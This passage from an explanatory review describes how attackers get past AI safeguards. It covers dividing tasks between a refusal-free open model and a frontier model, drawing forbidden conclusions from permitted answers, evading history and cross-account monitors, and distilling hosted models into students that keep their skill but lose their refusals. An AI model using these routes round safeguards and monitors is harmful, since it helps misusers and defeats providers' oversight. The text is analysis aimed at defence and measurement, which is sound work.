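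Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues provide. An attacker has no reason to divide these tasks between several models if one capable model will do the whole job.

### Images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts

Jones and colleagues ran three more experiments. In the first, the image generator DALL-E 3 made a picture of a clothed person, and an older open model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, altered it to show nudity. The researchers graded these images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one, so the results don't depend on GPT-4's judgement.

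For the other two, they automated splitting the task, since a person may not see how to split every task. The weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples.

| Task | Best single model (%) | Best pair (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images, everyday activities | 4.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
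| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | 2.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Explicit images, yoga poses | 12.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| Hacking scripts | 10.8 | 21.5 | 10.7 |
| Manipulative posts, one simulated reader | 68.0 | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| Manipulative posts, two simulated readers | 25.3 | 33.7 | 8.4 |

The gains from the automated method are smaller. For posts aimed at one reader, most of the improvement came from the procedure itself. Mistral 7B's score rose from 47.3% to 68.0% when it followed the same steps without Claude, and Claude's help added only 3.7 points. This experiment is also the furthest from real misuse, because GPT-4 simulated the readers' reactions, using old posts by accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation.

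### Tests with later models

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, all long superseded. Brown and colleagues designed a harder test around 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They kept only questions that strong models without safeguards agreed on, that a safeguarded model refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. In their main experiment, a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, divided each question, put the parts to a frontier model and assembled an answer. The next section covers how much an attacker can learn by putting many such questions to one model.

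GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, raised this to at most 18.7%. Qwen reached at most 33.2% when it divided the questions and answered the parts itself. Together the two models reached 50.6%, with a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained on harmless examples to divide questions better. The composition gain was therefore about 17 points over Qwen alone, far less than the 49-point difference between the combined score and GPT-5's direct score.

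Dividing the work gave no advantage against models with weaker safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7% under the best jailbreaks and 82.0% when Qwen divided the questions, so testing Gemini on its own would have found the problem. Dividing the work helped most with GPT-5, which was the hardest model to jailbreak. Better safeguards on one model can therefore make dividing the work more attractive relative to jailbreaking.

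The closest follow-up with 2026 models comes from Microsoft. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) removed the refusals from four open-weight models and let them consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The open model controlled the task throughout and decided what to ask, whereas Jones and colleagues had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. The tasks came from CyBench, a set of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses known vulnerabilities in real software. Each benchmark supplied 43 automatically graded tasks, so no language model had to judge success.

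The researchers counted a gain only on tasks that met three conditions:

- The frontier model could solve the task.
- It refused the task under added safety instructions.
- The open model failed it in three attempts, with the same supporting software but no one to consult.

The table shows how many tasks met these conditions with GPT-5.5, and how many of them the open model solved once it could consult GPT-5.5.

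| Open-weight model | CyBench: eligible tasks | CyBench: newly solved | BountyBench: eligible tasks | BountyBench: newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 21 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 21 | 6 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The open model's ability to use help mattered a great deal. On one BountyBench task, Gemma-4-31B consulted the frontier model three times, tested what it received and succeeded. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of similar size, consulted Opus 18, 21 and 27 times in its three attempts and failed each time, partly because it kept sending questions about files that only it could open. A developer can't work out a pair's composition gain from the two models' separate scores. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but only Gemma solved more with GPT-5.5.

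The refusals came from safety instructions that the researchers added. Without those instructions, GPT-5.5 alone solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks, including every task in the "eligible" column. The experiment shows that dividing a task can get around a strict refusal policy, but an attacker using GPT-5.5 as deployed would not have needed a second model for those tasks.

Provider safeguards did block the requests in a separate biology test. Russinovich and colleagues used a 100-point scale to score written answers about eight steps of a hypothetical attack. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when asked directly, and Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone. The supporting software raised Gemma's score to 75.3, and consulting GPT-5.5 raised it to 83.1, so GPT-5.5 accounted for 7.8 points of the 20.8-point improvement. The gains were generally larger for knowledge with many legitimate uses and smaller where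 the questions revealed their purpose. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers caution that higher scores may not translate into real-world capability.

There is evidence that attackers outside the laboratory use several models, but little evidence of how much they gain by doing so. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned users who appeared to use more than one model. A covert influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI mostly saw attackers improving tactics they already had. Neither report shows that the attackers needed more than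 one model.

OpenAI could interrupt these operations by closing accounts, because an attacker who divides work this way needs the hosted model for every new task. Closing accounts is less effective if the attacker first trains an open model on the hosted model's answers, as in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), and then uses the open model alone.

### What changes as open-weight models improve

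A stronger open-weight model can increase the composition gain by making better use of a frontier model's help, but it can also reduce the gain because it needs that help for fewer tasks. The first effect was larger in the Microsoft experiment, where Gemma-4-31B solved eight of its 14 eligible CyBench tasks and Gemma-4-12B solved two of its 21. Russinovich and colleagues expect that larger open models might gain even more.

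Brown and colleagues found the second effect when they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with much larger open models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on the biology questions alone and 78% with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but its starting score of 34% was low partly because of refusals, which an attacker could remove with further training. The researchers spent less time tuning these attacks, so the true gains may be somewhat larger.

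The two experiments suggest that the composition gain is greatest when the open model is good enough to manage the work but still well behind the frontier. A smaller gain beyond that point doesn't mean the risk is falling. The pair with Qwen3-235B had no composition gain, yet it outscored the pair with Qwen2.5-7B by more than 20 points because the open model could do most of the job alone. No developer can monitor that model's use or cut off access to it.

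Open models had not caught up with closed ones by mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. One open model occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past its refusals. Aspen Digital reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, did better than the open models in this comparison but remained significantly behind the newest frontier models in a joint British and American evaluation. Each advance in closed models can reopen the gap for at least a few months, which renews the reason to combine them with open ones.

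Attackers would still have some reasons to combine models even if the gap closed. Brown and colleagues point out that a hosted copy of the same model may run a hundred times faster than one on an attacker's own computer, which allows far more attempts in the same time. The hosted service may also have search tools or private data that the attacker lacks. Two models of similar overall ability can also have different strengths. For instance, one may know more while the other reasons more reliably over a long task.

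## Adding up permitted answers from one model

A single hosted model can reveal a forbidden answer over a series of replies, even if its safeguards correctly classify each reply as harmless. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an information leak, as database researchers did before, and proposes a way to measure and limit it.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden conclusions

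Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, such as working malware. Anyone who reads the output can tell whether the attempt succeeded. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind. An inferential adversary wants to know something and doesn't care which outputs it comes from. For example, a fraudster might use ordinary answers about banking and phone use to work out how to cheat elderly people, without receiving a scam script. A filter that blocked every forbidden output would stop the security adversary but might not hinder the inferential one at all.

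To measure an inferential adversary's success, one has to compare what they believe before and after using the model. Suppose a forbidden question has one correct answer. Let p(before) be the probability that the adversary gives to that answer at the start, and p(after) the probability they give to it at the end. The impermissible information leakage is:

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

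The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown in relative terms. On its own it can mislead. An adversary who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 have both become nine times as confident, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20 in both cases. But the first now probably knows the answer and the second almost certainly doesn't. Multiplying by p(after) separates them:

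0.9 × 2.20 = 1.98

0.009 × 2.20 = 0.02

The first leak is a hundred times larger. The measure also excludes confidence the adversary gains in wrong answers. Mutual information, a more standard measure, would count a reply as a leak if it convinced the adversary of something false and harmless.

### A test on hazardous knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept only the questions that a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, classed as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The adversary was a much smaller model, which sent the target six questions it had generated. The researchers compared the probability that the smaller model assigned to the correct option before and after this exchange. They ran each attack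 five times and excluded questions that the smaller model already answered with high confidence.

For comparison, the small model also used an adapted version of PAIR, a jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past the target's safeguards. The table shows the average leakage with its standard error, and the average number of filter flags per attack.

| Method | Small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
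|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Separate questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Jailbreak (PAIR) | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Jailbreak (PAIR) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Separate questions leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons and set off fewer flags. Three of the differences were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.0004 and 0.034, but the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not (p = 0.317). If the scores use natural logarithms, a score of 0.95 corresponds to an adversary raising the probability they give the correct option from 25% to about 81%, and 0.16 corresponds to raising it from 25% to about 38%.

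The choice of questions favoured the first method. The filter would flag every question if someone asked it outright, and PAIR had to get the whole question past it. Other models' safeguards might not have blocked these questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, and that splitting a question lowered accuracy when the target model would have answered it directly. The experiment is good evidence that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, but weaker evidence of how much this helps a real attacker.

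### A limit on total leakage

To defend against inferential adversaries, Glukhov and colleagues propose a rule they call information censorship. A mechanism sits between the model and the user and can alter or withhold replies. The mechanism meets the (k, ε) limit if the expected leakage from any k questions is at most ε. This must hold for every forbidden question on the provider's list and for every adversary whose prior beliefs are in a set Φ. The limit is a leakage budget like the one differential privacy sets for databases.

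Nobody can check every possible set of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, then:

total leakage from k answers ≤ kε + dependence term

The theorem applies to a mechanism that judges each answer without seeing the others, since an adversary can start a new conversation for every question. The dependence term measures how much each answer has in common with the earlier ones, beyond what the correct answer to the forbidden question explains. It is zero if the answers are independent once that correct answer is fixed, or if the correct answer determines them.

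An invented example shows why the dependence term is needed. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One reply gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and a random digit, and another gives the random digit. Either reply alone reveals nothing about the secret, so ε and kε are both 0. Anyone with both replies can subtract to get the secret, so the dependence term must account for the whole leak. A provider that limited each answer separately and assumed independence would miss this kind of leak.

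Even without dependence, the limit soon stops being informative. Suppose a question has four options that the adversary considers equally likely. The most they can learn is which option is correct, which raises its probability from 0.25 to 1 and leaks ln 4, or about 1.39. If each answer may leak up to 0.1, the theorem limits the leakage from 13 answers to 1.3, slightly below that maximum. For 14 answers the limit is 1.4, which exceeds the maximum, so from then on the theorem would hold even if the adversary had learned the correct option for certain.

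*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) links leakage to rate limits by showing that halving the information each reply leaks roughly doubles the number of queries an attacker needs.

### Random refusals and their cost

Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that would satisfy the limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise sends something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The provider sets t as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

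t = ε / (the largest expected leakage that any single answer could cause)

If one answer could reveal the correct option out of four, an ε of 0.1 gives t = 0.1 / 1.39, or about 7%, so the mechanism would refuse about 93% of the time.

This limits the average leak, but an adversary who gets a real answer still learns everything in it. If the mechanism decides independently each time, someone who asks the same question 14 times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one real answer (1 − 0.928^14). Differential privacy is stricter here because it limits how much any possible result can reveal. A provider could repeat its earlier refusal whenever it saw the same question, but it would have to recognise rewordings, as would the owner of a noisy database.

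To keep the total leakage from 14 answers at 0.1, the provider would have to divide that budget among them. Each answer could then leak about 0.007, and the mechanism would give a real answer only about once in 194 requests.

The service refuses honest users at the same rate. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, the service keeps only a fraction t of its value, which is 7% in the first example. The formula is based on the most revealing question anyone could ask, so the service refuses harmless questions just as often. The provider could exempt harmless questions, but would first have to know that their answers could not contribute to a forbidden conclusion, which is the original problem.

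A further theorem shows that other mechanisms face a similar trade-off. A reply that meets the limit can be very informative to an honest user only if what the user wants to know is largely separate from the forbidden subject, or if the reply makes an adversary more confident in some permitted answer. A medical researcher whose legitimate question overlaps heavily with a forbidden one would be among the worst affected.

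### Whose prior beliefs?

The guarantee covers only adversaries whose prior beliefs are in the set Φ, which the provider has to choose. A database owner who uses differential privacy doesn't have to make this choice.

Making Φ very broad is safe but makes the mechanism useless. An adversary who starts at a probability of 0.001 and ends up certain has gained ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so including that adversary in Φ cuts t from 7% to about 1.4%. The possible gain grows without limit as the starting probability falls, so if Φ sets no lower bound on that probability, t falls towards zero and the model answers almost nothing.

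A narrower Φ can leave out the people who matter most, such as a specialist who lacks one detail and may complete the forbidden answer from a reply that would mean nothing to a beginner. The provider can't rank questions by danger without knowing what the asker already knows. Many database researchers avoided the same difficulty by making the closed-world assumption.

Other developers' releases also change what an adversary knows. A provider might set its limits for people with a textbook and a search engine, and a rival might then release a model that answers half of the remaining questions. The provider's mechanism would be unchanged, but Φ would no longer describe its users. The provider would have to revise Φ whenever the release set grew.

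### Monitoring one user's history

These calculations also need a list of forbidden questions with known answers, which rarely exists for open-ended text. Stateful monitoring replaces the calculation with a judgement about whether each request, considered alongside the user's earlier ones, suggests a harmful aim. Like query auditing in a database, it depends on a record of past requests. But it can only estimate whether the user has a harmful aim, whereas auditing sum queries can prove that one more answer would expose a secret.

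Brown and colleagues developed Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to measure how well this works. BSD narrowed 4,800 candidates to the 50 biology questions described in the previous section. To test detection, the researchers treated requests derived from these questions as harmful and requests derived from WMDP questions, which leading models answer freely, as harmless. The two groups cover similar subjects, so a monitor can't tell them apart just by recognising biology.

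AUC, the measure of detection used here, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, applied to one request at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of a divided question. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

The simplest way to use a history is to show the monitor a user's most recent requests, but harmless requests can push the important ones out of view. Brown and colleagues' monitor scored every request in the user's history and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then read this collection and decided whether to block the user. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

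The monitors still raised many false alarms. The table shows what share of flags were correct when the researchers set each monitor to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The rows differ in how thinly an attacker spread harmful requests among harmless ones.

| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Correct flags, one request at a time (%) | Correct flags, stored history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
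| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4 | 18.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

A stored history made the monitor far less sensitive to dilution, but at least 81% of its flags were wrong. (Brown and colleagues call this figure a false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags.) A provider that blocked everyone flagged would lock out four to seven honest users for each attacker. The ratio would be worse on a service where attackers were rarer than in the test. Such flags might help staff choose which accounts to review, but they are a poor basis for automatic bans.

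The method also relies on harmful requests looking at least slightly more suspicious than harmless ones. If every part of a divided task looks completely ordinary, the 30 stored requests may include none of those parts.

### Better detection within one conversation

Later monitors do better when the whole attack takes place in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each harmful task was split into three to thirteen harmless-looking parts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95.

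All the monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the overall goal. A flag raised after data has been stolen is too late to prevent the theft, and a very early one may stop legitimate work. A monitor with a high AUC can therefore still often raise the alarm at the wrong time.

Monitors can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to do this for each token (a word or part of a word). They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless examples in a calibration set. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text.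 It slowed the service by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, so a provider could run it on everything. But however accurate a monitor is, if it examines only one conversation at a time, it will miss the parts of a task that are in other conversations.

### Attacks spread over several accounts

Brown and colleagues' history monitor depends on the provider being able to connect all of a user's requests. A user who changes accounts starts with an empty history. The researchers point out that switching accounts takes time and may require new payment details or identity checks, and that frequent switching can look suspicious. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to get.

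Attackers have already divided work in this way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets, splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered the campaign later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

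Their own monitor tries to do this while an attack is still under way. It works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from any account.
3. If a group collects enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the worst examples together.
4. The system refuses the current request if the reviewer sees a coordinated attack.

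The researchers hid simulated attacks on hacking puzzles among ordinary conversations. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0%, with false alarms in 2.72% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to around 99% of requests.

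Both monitors became less effective as harmless traffic grew, and a large service may have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% means 14,700 wrongly interrupted conversations in every million. Six testers who knew how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that rewording could scatter one attack over several groups, so the researchers compared each request with more than one group. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts.

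*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not consider which account sent a request. It uses a model trained to place requests that serve the same malicious aim close together, even if they are about different subjects. It compares each new request with all earlier traffic and blocks it if it appears to share a malicious aim with a previous one. TwinGate interrupted about 77% of malicious aims while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An aim counted as interrupted if TwinGate blocked any one part of the attack, even if the attacker could replace that part or try again.

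### When the provider can't tell who combines the answers

Months later, a group with the same lead author found a limit that applies to TwinGate and many other monitors (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*). They consider a service that receives three requests from three unconnected accounts. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers may each want one answer for a legitimate purpose. If the requests are identical in both cases, every monitor must treat the cases alike, either letting the attacker succeed or blocking the strangers. Reading the model's activations doesn't help, because they are also identical.

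This matters less if honest users return under recognisable accounts while attackers always arrive under new ones, because the monitor can treat a new account as a warning. In the researchers' calculations, an ideal monitor could then stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same things, provided that attackers couldn't retry. If honest users also arrived under new accounts, it would have to block 17.5%.

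Retries removed most of the advantage in the favourable case. To stop an attacker, the monitor must block one necessary part every time the attacker asks for it, so it must also keep blocking honest users who ask again. When the monitor could block at most 1% of harmless requests, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen.

The researchers tested working monitors on 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do when asked directly. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code used in these tasks. Each monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No monitor stopped the attacks within both limits, including one that was told exactly which piece of code each request would supply. On types of task that were new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first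 attempt and all succeeded by the second.

TwinGate blocked none of the attacks in this test at the setting that respected both limits. This doesn't contradict its earlier result, because the earlier test used general harmless requests, while this one included honest users asking for exactly what the attacker wanted. How often that happens on a real service is unknown. This test also used synthetic tasks and let attackers obtain new accounts that the service could not link. Its results are therefore a warning about the worst case, and real monitors may do better where suitable accounts are scarce or few honest users need the same pieces.

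Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that providers need evidence or controls beyond the requests themselves. Providers could link accounts more reliably, make new accounts harder to create, or restrict what users can do with the answers. The first two measures reduce privacy and make access harder for honest users. The third is possible when the model's code runs in an environment that the provider controls, but not when users can copy an answer and use it elsewhere.

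Spreading questions over several companies has much the same effect as using unconnected accounts. Each company sees only the questions sent to it, and the companies would have to share information about their customers' conversations to connect them. Separate leakage budgets would also add up, like the privacy losses of the two hospitals, and the total leak could exceed their sum if the answers depended on one another.

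## Training another model on released outputs

An attacker can collect answers from a hosted model and train an open-weight model on them. The result is a third model, released by neither developer, with some of the hosted model's skill and none of its safeguards. Each developer may have tested its own release correctly, since the hosted model refuses harmful requests and the open-weight model, as published, lacked the skill to be dangerous.

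Training adjusts the weights of the open model (the student) to make it more likely to produce the answers of the hosted model (the teacher). If those answers rest on general knowledge or methods, the student may also apply that knowledge or those methods to requests that are not in the log. A log with no harmful text can therefore make a model better at harmful work.

An attacker who trains a student model needs the hosted model only while collecting its answers, whereas one who divides each task between two models needs it for every task. If the provider later tightens the safeguards or retires the hosted model, the attacker still has the student on their own hardware. If the attacker publishes the student's weights, they become part of everyone else's release set too.

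### Harmless chemistry answers and hazardous tasks

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, by Kaunismaa and colleagues, tested this with eight hazardous chemistry tasks that Anthropic had earlier used to evaluate its own safeguards. The main teacher model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the main student was a version of Llama 3.3 70B altered so that it never refuses. The researchers trained the student on about 5,000 of Claude's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They filtered out anything that looked directly useful for the hazardous tasks, so any improvement had to come from harmless material.

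They measured how much of the distance between the original student and an unrestricted teacher the training covered:

recovery = (trained student − original student) / (unrestricted teacher − original student)

In an invented example, the original student scores 2, the trained student 3 and the unrestricted teacher 4.5. Training recovers (3 − 2) / (4.5 − 2) = 40% of the gap between the original student and the teacher. The actual figure for Llama 3.3 70B was 38.8%.

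Recovery differs from composition gain. A safeguarded teacher refuses these tasks, so the original student is the best single artifact in the example, and the composition gain is 1 point. If the danger threshold were 2.5, the original student would pass and the trained one would fail, but at 3.5 both would pass. The same 1-point improvement would be only 20% recovery if the unrestricted teacher scored 7, so a developer can't tell from the recovery percentage alone whether a combination is dangerous.

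The result depends heavily on how the answers are graded. An older method, which counted the technical keywords in an answer, gave a recovery of 61.5%, but an answer can contain the right words and still be useless. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead had a language model compare the main stages of each answer with those of reference answers. They tested this method against the judgments of specialists, who compared 120 pairs of answers on four of the tasks. It matched the specialists' choice of the better answer in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for keyword counting and 72% for choosing the longer answer. Because length predicted the specialists' choices so well, the researchers kept the answers to similar lengths in nearly all their experiments.

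They also planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The new method lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes, compared with 10.5% for keyword counting. It therefore missed about half of them, on tasks where a single error can ruin the procedure. The experiment is good evidence that the student's written answers improved, but weaker evidence that someone could follow them successfully.

Two comparisons suggest that the improvement came from the teacher. Training the student on its own answers, or on a similar quantity of chemistry textbooks, improved the student little and sometimes made it worse.

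The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time:

| What varied | Lower result | Recovery (%) | Higher result | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 |
| Teacher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8 | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1 |
| Subject of the harmless answers | Another branch of chemistry | 11.2 | The closest branch | 33.7 |
| Type of answers | Harmless | 33.7 | Harmful | 50.9 |

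The teacher made the largest difference. Recovery rose with each new model from Anthropic or OpenAI, although the student stayed the same. All these percentages use Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unrestricted score as the upper end of the scale. The 71.1% figure therefore means that the open student model had come much closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model less than a year old, not that it had most of Claude 4 Opus's ability. On one task, the student scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

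Performance on some tasks was still improving at 10,000 training answers, while on others it stopped improving after about 500. Providers that hope to catch log collectors by their request volume may therefore miss some, because 500 requests could come from one busy customer.

Training on answers from outside the closest field improved the student much less, even though those answers looked similar in length and layout, so the student was learning more than Claude's style. A provider might therefore have to restrict only a fairly narrow set of harmless subjects. But in a trial with stricter safeguards, an experimental Anthropic system that used classifiers to block chemical weapons requests refused 99.92% of the harmless questions from the main experiment, which would have made it almost unusable for honest chemists. The researchers still obtained about 4,000 answers that the system permitted.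 Training on these produced a recovery of 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for answers from an unguarded model, so the safeguards gave no measurable protection against this attack.

Safeguards helped by keeping harmful answers out of the log. Training on harmful answers produced a recovery of 50.9%, so restricting the student to harmless ones cut the effect by about a third. Switching to a newer teacher easily outweighed that reduction. All the models tested are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the dependence on teacher strength suggests that a developer can't assume a result from last year's teacher will hold for a newer one.

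### What passes through unrelated data

Training on Claude's answers taught chemistry because the answers contained it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that outputs can also pass on a trait with no visible connection to their content. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding everything except numbers, they trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on number lists from a malicious model likewise led other models to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

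The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same weights, that is, from the same base model, and generally disappeared when their base models were unrelated. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why.

Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. For any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each part of the output moves when each weight moves. A student trained to remove this difference shifts its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that shift and the teacher's own change is:

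dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

Because a squared length can't be negative, each small step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompt is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights no longer has the same effect in both.

The language-model experiments concerned preferences and behaviour, not hazardous expertise. But in a much smaller network, an ability also transferred from teacher to student. The student learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating its teacher's responses to random noise, without training on any digits or on the outputs used to classify them.

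If a developer publishes a base model's weights along with outputs from a more heavily trained version of the same model, others can train the base model on those outputs. Reading the outputs for dangerous content, or filtering them with a classifier, might not reveal what the base model would learn from them. This risk is lower when the outputs come from a closed model and are used to train an unrelated open model, which would have to learn from the visible content.

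A company study found a similar result. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek was 45 percentage points more censored on topics sensitive in China than on matched topics. The trained models improved at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. The researchers work for CTGT, which markets such models to financial firms and so had an interest in this result.

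The study implies a safety risk, because a tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also a trait, and a student model may acquire its teacher's skill without that tendency. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that distillation can copy a model's capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

Yu and colleagues also found that a student trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score as one taught by a stronger model. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not find this in chemistry. This may be because the finance student already had the relevant knowledge and only needed practice using it, while the chemistry student lacked the knowledge. If so, an outside log is most dangerous where the open model lacks knowledge.

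### Learning from several teachers

An attacker may have logs from several developers' models. A student trained on all of them could in principle learn each teacher's strengths, but mixing their answers can also make the student worse. Two teachers may solve the same problem in incompatible ways, and their effects on the student's weights can partly cancel out.

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, tried to prevent this with a method called COMPACT. For each problem, it gives more weight to a teacher whose reasoning resembles the other teachers', makes the student more confident in the correct answer and is easy enough for the student to follow. The table compares COMPACT with two earlier methods that use several teachers. In Committee, the teachers review each other's reasoning. Merge-of-Thought (MoT) averages the weights of students trained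 with different teachers. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Committee | MoT | COMPACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 77.2 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.4 | 88.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 83.5 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Multi-step factual questions (StrategyQA) | 68.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 72.9 |
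| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 30.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 46.4 |

Committee left the student worse than before on three of the five tests, and MoT left it worse on two. COMPACT improved the student on all five, though barely on common-sense questions. The methods also differ in ways other than how they combine teachers, so the table doesn't isolate what a second teacher adds. It does show that training on several logs can make the student worse than using none if the attacker combines them badly.

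A competent attacker would test the student and discard any log that made it worse. If a developer tries and fails to combine two logs, that may only show that the developer chose a poor method. Cui and colleagues tested ordinary reasoning, so it is still unknown how well hazardous expertise from several teachers combines.

### Collection on an industrial scale

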